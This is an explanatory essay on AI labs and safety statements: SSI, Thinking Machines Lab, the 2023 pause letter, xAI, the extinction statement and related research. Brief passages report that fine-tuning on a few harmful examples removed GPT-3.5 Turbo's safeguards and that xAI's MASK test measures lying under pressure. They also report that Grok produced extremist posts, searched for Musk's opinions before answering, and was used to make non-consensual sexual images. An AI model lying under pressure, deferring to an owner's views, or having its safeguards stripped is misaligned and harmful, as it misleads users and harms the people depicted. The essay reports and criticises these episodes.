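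That is a significant concession, because OpenAI and Anthropic had long defended their products by arguing that society needs time to adjust to each new model. If Sutskever now agrees, the main remaining advantage of SSI's approach is that it can choose when to make its first release without a competitor forcing the decision. Gradual release also works less well if the first system released is already far ahead of anything the public has seen.

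Sutskever was more confident about SSI's funding. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. He added that new ideas don't need the largest computers, noting that the researchers who invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment. He said the answer to how SSI would make money would "reveal itself".

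SSI has since moved from proving its idea towards building the best system with it. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply enough of its newest chips to increase the lab's computing power tenfold. Reuters put the planned investment at $5 billion. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. SSI, too, now depends on a large technology company for chips and capital.

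In August, Globes reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, said a first model was days away. But FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated November 14, still counts no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the company's 29 months and gives a 5% chance of one before the end of the year. The company has raised about $8 billion, so Sutskever can probably resist the investors' pressure for some time.

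### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, ten months after the crisis, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab with Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and other former OpenAI researchers. The company raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion, and is one of the best funded of the new research companies that the press calls neolabs.

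Thinking Machines Lab said it aimed to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's own needs. It promised to publish papers and code, unlike SSI, which kept its research secret. Safety was one of several commitments, and the lab said it would prevent misuse of its models and share data and methods with outside alignment researchers.

The company's first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. Customers use it to train models that other companies have made free to download. They supply the data and write the training procedure, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own chips. Tinker keeps costs down with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original unchanged. Suppose one layer of a model is a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or almost 16.8 million. Tinker would learn a correction *BA*, making the customized layer *W* + *BA*. If *B*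 has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

Tinker spreads control over AI more widely, which should appeal to anyone who fears concentrated power. But by making training easier, it can also make it easier to remove a model's safeguards, which raises the risk of misuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Thinking Machines vetted Tinker's first users, which reduces the risk, but vetting gets harder as the number of customers grows.

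Thinking Machines Lab soon lost some of its founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and OpenAI said almost at once that it was rehiring him and Metz. Nobody involved has publicly attributed the departures to disputes about safety. The company kept growing, and NVIDIA took a stake in it and agreed to supply computing systems that use at least a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

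Thinking Machines was founded by people who left another lab, but there is little reason to call it a safety breakaway. Murati had serious complaints about Altman's honesty, yet she helped to restore him, stayed for most of a year and did not give safety as her reason for leaving. The one lesson she visibly took from the crisis was to weaken the board's check on the chief executive. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, so they could not remove her as OpenAI's directors removed Altman.

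Schulman is a partial exception. He and Sutskever signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Schulman added that labs should start designing these methods voluntarily.

### Whether anyone can check the word "safe"

SSI has released nothing that an outsider could test to see whether its work is safe. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that by "safe" he means "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of moderating content for internet companies. He told Bloomberg in 2024 that a safe superintelligence should not harm humanity on a large scale, and that engineers should build safety into the system instead of adding guardrails afterwards.

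The comparison with nuclear power is less helpful to SSI than it sounds, because reactors are subject to outside checks and SSI has not described any for its own work. A reactor's operator must submit the design to a regulator, who can refuse a licence, and inspectors return for as long as the reactor runs.

In the 2025 interview, Sutskever offered a more specific goal: an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, since the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, in which case people could lose out. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion and said that capping the power of the strongest systems would also help. He was candid about the difficulty, but he was too unsure of the goal for anyone to judge his company by it yet.

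SSI has not released a model, so its defenders can point out that it has not exposed the public to one. Secrecy also keeps its methods from competitors who might use them carelessly, and Sutskever made a similar argument at OpenAI in 2016. SSI has also given up more than two years of possible revenue. But its investors have borne most of that cost, while the founders' shares have become far more valuable.

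NVIDIA says it invested in SSI after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", so SSI could give the same access to a government institute or an independent evaluator without publishing anything. NVIDIA presumably wanted to know whether the research would work and lead to chip sales, and it has not said whether it looked at the safety of what SSI plans to build.

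## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered his own AI company, xAI, on March 9.

### The proposed pause

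The institute wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause that included all the main developers. If the developers couldn't arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models.

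The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. It admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that these measures would take longer than six months.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced labs might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute quoted this and added, "That point is now." The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about when such measures would be needed.

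The institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". It later suggested a limit on the amount of computing used to train a model, which most researchers consider a good guide to its abilities. Inspectors could in principle check such a limit, because a training run of that size needs a large data centre. But the institute gave no figure and did not say who would inspect.

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, still opposed the pause because he thought the research would happen in China instead. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was probably true, but a pause long enough for governments to set up regulators might also have let a competitor catch up.

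### Who signed and why Altman objected

The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and its website now counts 31,810 signatures. The company heads who signed at the start included Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small London lab (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). None was close to training a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would have had little effect on their work.

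The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Altman's name appeared on the list at first, but an OpenAI spokeswoman told reporters he had not added it, according to Carrier Management (2023). The institute said the letter had leaked early and some people had maliciously added false names. Anthropic's spokesman told Kahn only that it was helpful to debate different approaches to safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter a collective action problem, meaning that no company wanted to stop unless the others did.

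Altman gave his objections at an MIT event on April 13. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he had no plans to start training it for some time, and that he thought the institute had overlooked the dangers of products OpenAI was building on GPT-4.

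Altman was right that a limit on training doesn't restrict how people use a finished model. But if OpenAI wasn't about to train a successor, it could have promised to wait six months with little change to its plans, on condition that Google and the others promised the same. Altman also had a commercial reason not to make that promise, because the pause applied only above the level of GPT-4 and competitors could have used the time to catch up with OpenAI.

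Researchers who worried more about existing harms objected for other reasons. Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter, thought the institute was feeding hype about AI's power when the real dangers included concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts were unhappy about how the institute had used their work, and that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

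### The study of signatories' motives

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first 100 people on the list with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

"Why They're Worried", a 2023 study of experts who signed the pause letter, gives no overall percentage for how many expected or wanted the pause, but it reports that "almost none" of the participants signed with much hope that it would happen. They were more divided on whether it should happen. Some wanted a pause, and one opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all, but "more than a few" thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears.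 The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

The signatories in the study signed anyway because they all thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter could give companies an excuse to be careful without looking weak.

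The study is unreviewed coursework, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. The institute had personally invited many early signatories, so they may also differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when it was clear that no lab would pause, so some people may have remembered being more doubtful in March than they were. Even so, the people who answered were mostly using the letter to raise an alarm, which is a good reason not to treat a signature as support for every demand in a text.

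### What the letter achieved

No lab paused in response. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so at least one company was training the kind of model the institute had asked labs not to train. No head of a leading lab publicly offered to stop if the others would.

Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom". This was more modest than the institute's published statement in March, when it called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope".

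The letter did better at getting attention. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and points to the White House's safety commitments from AI companies and the British government's plans for a summit. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming voters and officials on their own, and the European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter with Tegmark, thought the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

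Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the lab Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with developers by implying that nobody else cared about humanity. Hoffman had a competing lab to protect, but the institute did need the developers' cooperation, since only they could have paused voluntarily. Developers are also less likely to trust a call to stop if one of the people making it is preparing to compete with them.

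### The founding of xAI and the charge of hypocrisy

Musk registered X.AI Corporation in Nevada, listing himself as its only director and authorizing the sale of 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The pause letter came out 13 days later. Journalists found the filing in mid-April, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* pointed out that it conflicted with his call for a pause. Musk introduced xAI to the public in July.

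Musk did not break the letter's terms by starting xAI, because the proposed six-month pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had no system yet. xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, in November, after the pause would have ended, and acknowledged that GPT-4 was better.

Musk had nothing to lose from the pause, because xAI could have hired staff and bought chips while OpenAI paused. Signing the letter therefore required no sacrifice that would show he was sincere. He also didn't tell the public about xAI when he asked its future competitors to stop, and that omission is a fairer complaint than the claim that he broke his word.

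There is better evidence that Musk really feared AI. In 2017 he called it a vastly greater risk than North Korea and thought competition over it was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2023). In June 2023 he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to be on record as supporting it (Mollman, 2023). The next month he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well.

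Musk's support for a pause was consistent with his founding of xAI. Someone who expects a race can ask everyone to call it off and still prepare to compete. Altman made much the same case for starting OpenAI in 2015, as did Anthropic's founders in 2021. Musk could have backed up his position by promising that xAI would stop if the other labs did. He had not made that promise by July 2025, by which time xAI was advertising Grok 4 as "the world's most powerful AI model" (post reproduced in Fortune (2025)) and stopping would have required a sacrifice.

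### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Musk's plan for making AI safe grew out of his quarrel with OpenAI. In December 2022 he wrote that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying, was deadly. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth above all and try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe.

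The plan has some merit, because an AI that honestly reports what it knows and intends is easier to supervise, and a model trained to give the approved answer might learn to hide others. But an AI could be curious about people without caring about their welfare, just as biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. It could also understand the world very accurately and use that understanding for ends nobody wants. Musk's argument therefore needs some reason to think that a curious AI would also be kind or obedient.

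Musk recruited 11 co-founders for xAI, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser. The recruits did not say that they had left their employers over safety, and Musk had left OpenAI after losing a fight for control. xAI is a breakaway lab mainly because of Musk's history and because he presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI.

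### The safety framework

xAI was slow to turn this into rules. It was one of the companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. The draft that xAI (2025) published on February 10 had placeholders where the limits should have been. For a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists average 22.1%, the draft limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months and missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model.

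The Future of Life Institute, whose letter Musk had signed, gave xAI a D for safety that summer. Fortune (2025) reports that the institute found no major AI company adequately prepared for the risks of advanced models.

xAI's final framework, dated August 20 (xAI, 2025), set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The first, on weapons, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If a model answers 4% of them and each attempt is independent, a person who asks 20 times has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one answer, unless xAI notices and blocks the account.

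xAI assessed the risk of loss of control with a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The company could release a model that was dishonest less than half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. A longer version added that xAI had not said whether Grok met the company's limit on weapons questions.

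The review is a little too harsh on MASK, since a model that lies under pressure would be hard to supervise. But allowing a 50% lie rate is very loose for a company that says it puts truth first. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 that November gave a rate of up to 49%, just under the limit.

xAI seems to have changed its framework more because of law than because of its own promises. xAI (2025) reissued the framework in December to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The version xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 follows the European Union's code of practice and is more thorough about when to test a model and how to report accidents. In it, xAI commits to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. xAI still describes the escape of a superintelligent system as "speculation". In the letter they signed three years earlier, its founder and others asked whether humanity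 should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

### Grok's failures

Several of Grok's failures involved truthfulness. In May 2025 it began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network, after xAI had told it not to worry about offending people. xAI apologised. Users then discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects.

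The worst harm came around the end of the year, when users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Thousands of these images appeared within hours, according to Blasting News' *xAI* (2026). The European Union and Britain's media regulator opened investigations, and California ordered xAI to stop. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for families, judged Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally and his companies, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

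One employee could change what Grok told millions of people, and xAI released an image tool without stopping a predictable misuse. These episodes don't directly test Musk's theory about superintelligence, because Grok didn't escape anyone's control, but they are a poor sign for the larger problem of controlling superintelligence. In its 2025 framework, xAI argued that putting Grok on X makes it safer because the public can see its mistakes and staff can correct them quickly. Quick correction works for a wrong answer, but a sexual image of a child does harm as soon as other people see it.

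### Departures and the merger into SpaceX

In June 2026 a former xAI manager, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for pressing for safety measures. Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer* reports that he joined in 2024 and lost his job in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He says Musk wanted rigorous testing but Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, repeatedly refused. The Center for AI Safety made Kim its president shortly before he sued.

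If Kim is right, Musk took safety more seriously than his company did. Other former employees blame Musk. Blasting News, relaying *The Verge* and TechCrunch, quotes one who called safety "a dead org at xAI" and reports a belief inside the company that safety meant censorship. No court has yet tested Kim's claims, and the other former employees are anonymous. On either account, Musk controlled xAI and could have overruled Ba.

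Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research. He said a dinner with Tegmark had inspired him. Ba and another co-founder, Tony Wu, left in February 2026, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy xAI. By then half of the 12 founders, a total that includes Musk, had left. Most did not give safety as a reason, and former employees also complained of poor direction and always trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

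Musk set up xAI as Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The SpaceX deal then made xAI part of a much larger business that was preparing to go public. xAI never had a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that could overrule its founder on safety. In September 2026, Musk publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but nobody at xAI has the power to hold him to it.

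## The 2023 extinction statement and the dispute over its signatories

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, but about two months later all three signed a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on May 30. Its single 22-word sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement does not call for any specific action.

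### Why the statement was one sentence long

Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, deliberately left policies out of the statement. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general fear of powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people might object to small details in a longer text. The pause letter had just run into that problem. Altman objected to its lack of technical detail, and some signatories disagreed with much of it.

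Another aim of the statement, according to its introduction, is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the worst risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, while her colleagues keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can free them all to speak at once. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private.

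According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact, which kept out the kind of false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. The center first showed the one-sentence statement to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to the labs.

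More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Besides Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, they included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The signatories also include founders of most of the breakaway labs: Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu of xAI, Ilya Sutskever, who later founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati and John Schulman, who later founded Thinking Machines Lab.

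Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and was the third winner of that Turing Award, did not sign. He has long argued that such fears are premature. According to the press release, no other leader at Meta signed either. Elon Musk also did not sign, although he had signed the far more demanding pause letter.

Most Americans seem to have accepted the statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same wording, although only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did so the following year. The executives risked little by signing it. Critics could embarrass them by quoting it, but the statement didn't commit them to any action.

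### Altman's testimony and OpenAI's proposed agency

Altman had been more specific on May 16, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he proposed a new American or global agency. He also defended OpenAI's existing products, saying their benefits "vastly outweigh the risks" and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

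He was much vaguer about extinction. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reads out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggyests that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and asks what his biggest nightmare is. Altman answers at length about jobs and is optimistic about them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry testifying beside him, tells the senators that Altman's worst fear is not unemployment and that Altman has never said what it is.

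Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and said this could happen in many ways. He still didn't mention extinction, even though the senator had just quoted his old warning about it. The exchange is a good argument for Hendrycks's approach, because a senator could hardly mistake a sentence comparing AI to nuclear war for a comment on employment, as he could with Altman's warning.

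On May 22 Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's proposal *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and wanted an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The agency could also set security requirements and restrict how developers released their systems. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

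The comparison with nuclear inspection is partly sound because a large training run is hard to hide. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use. But the same chips also do harmless work, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, so inspectors would find training much easier to watch than what happened afterwards.

OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. Its chief executive had criticised the pause letter only weeks before this proposal to slow down. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit and no way to measure capability that competing labs would accept. It said companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the agency's future rules as a first step, but didn't name any that it would adopt itself.

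Before Altman signed the extinction statement, he had published more concrete ideas than it contained. Critics who said he offered only alarm were wrong, but they could fairly say he hadn't committed OpenAI to anything.

### The charge of marketing

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) revived the argument when the statement appeared. The argument was that AI must be very powerful if it might end civilisation, so businesses unsure whether they need a chatbot may worry about being left behind. Meyer thought the statement appealed to Altman and Amodei because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

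The best reply is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people" and said the real risks were global warming and nuclear weapons. But other people who knew those risks well signed it, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has spent decades warning about nuclear war.

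The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed even though fear of AI might draw attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might address one of these dangers in time.

These signatures make it hard to believe that the statement was only an advertisement, but they are little evidence of the executives' motives. A chief executive may sincerely believe a warning and also welcome the publicity. Altman first published the warning, which Blumenthal later read out, in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and years before it had a product. He can't have written it to sell ChatGPT, though fear of AI later helped him recruit researchers and donors.

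OpenAI would have provided better evidence by giving its superalignment team the computing power it promised five weeks after the statement.

### Whether the warning distracted from present harms

Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised the pause letter, thought the executives were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from what their companies were doing. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes her as listing data theft, heavy energy use, the scaling of biases and the pollution of public information. The editors of *Nature* soon made a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today.

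Hendrycks had tried to answer this in the press release by saying that governments and companies should deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as the risk of extinction. His answer depends on the assumption that people can worry about one without neglecting the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people.

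The researchers ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

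Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few would probably look significant by luck.

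| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
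| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or barely moved, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

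The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Bender's supporters could reasonably point to it. But the third experiment was a better test, because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category, and it showed no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

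This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where he and Hoes work, that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments can't show what happens after months of such coverage, because participants read five headlines in one sitting. The estimates also seem to compare people who read headlines about existential risk with people who read nothing. If newspapers print stories about extinction in place of stories about biased software, a better comparison would be with people who read about biased software.

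The results are even less informative about institutions. A person can rate two dangers 8 out of 10 each, but a legislature has to divide its time between bills, and a foundation has to divide its money between projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings don't establish how existential warnings affect political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible.

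Legislative debates give this worry only limited support. The senators who questioned Altman asked about jobs, elections and personal data, and one who had a warning about extinction in front of him took it to be about employment. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The article also includes the objection that wealthy countries define the danger in a way that overlooks harm in poorer ones, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before chatbots. A survey of only Americans and Britons can't settle that objection.

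### Rules that could shut out rivals

According to the Los Angeles Times, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation before, and so had a say when officials wrote the rules. Salon also quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that the statement asked policymakers to reduce risk instead of asking for a pause, which would have been worse for OpenAI because it was ahead.

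OpenAI had partly answered this before the statement came out. Its May 22 proposal would let companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Altman said at the Senate hearing that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the most powerful models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). Under such a rule, OpenAI would be among the first companies regulated.

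A threshold protects most start-ups, though, but not the few that grow large enough to threaten the leading labs. Musk had registered xAI that March, and under a licensing rule he might have needed the agency's approval before training a model to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained and sold without a licence. OpenAI also had more revenue and staff to absorb the cost of inspections.

Licensing may still be a good idea. Drug companies must run expensive tests on new medicines, which discourages newcomers, but most people accept this because untested medicines can kill. Whether a licence for AI is worth the lost competition depends on how dangerous the models are and how officials word the rule.

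The extinction statement can't settle what the companies wanted because it proposes no rule. Meta, where LeCun worked, could have signed it and still opposed licences, and a professor could sign it while distrusting everything OpenAI proposed. The companies' lobbying after lawmakers had drafted bills is much better evidence.

### Why the signatories kept building

Goudarzi asked why anyone would keep improving a technology they feared so much. AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, she wrote, so if its makers were that worried, perhaps they should put the brakes on. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* raised the same objection more bluntly. The objection applies to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but not to most of the academic signatories, who weren't building frontier models.

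OpenAI answered in its May 22 proposal that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult." It argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and more groups were trying to build it. Stopping them all would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. On this view, a lab that closed would only remove one careful developer from the race.

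The head of an AI lab can sincerely fear extinction and still believe his lab should keep operating. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the lab closes and 9% if it carries on carefully. He should carry on, even though he finds both numbers appalling. But if his lab makes its competitors hurry, the chance might rise to 11%, and then he should close it. Nobody can estimate such risks accurately enough to tell 9% from 11%, and the head of a lab has obvious reasons to prefer the estimate that lets him carry on.

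OpenAI's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. An agency that could inspect every large AI project and enforce a yearly limit on progress would have most of the powers it needed to stop progress, since it could set the limit at zero. If OpenAI thought such an agency was workable, it had less reason to call a halt impractical, and if it did not, its main proposal was unlikely to improve safety.

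The fear of being the only one to stop is more reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the three chief executives didn't say they would stop if the others did. They wouldn't have had to act on that promise until their rivals agreed, and governments would have learned that the labs were willing. Antitrust law might have made a private agreement between them risky, but each could have asked a government to arrange a public one.

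OpenAI also argued that superintelligence would lead to a much better world, so a small chance of disaster might be worth taking. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Some people would accept those odds in return for cures and prosperity, but the labs would be taking that risk for everyone, including people who would refuse it. OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how they could do so.

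### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The next widely signed warning came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* says the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

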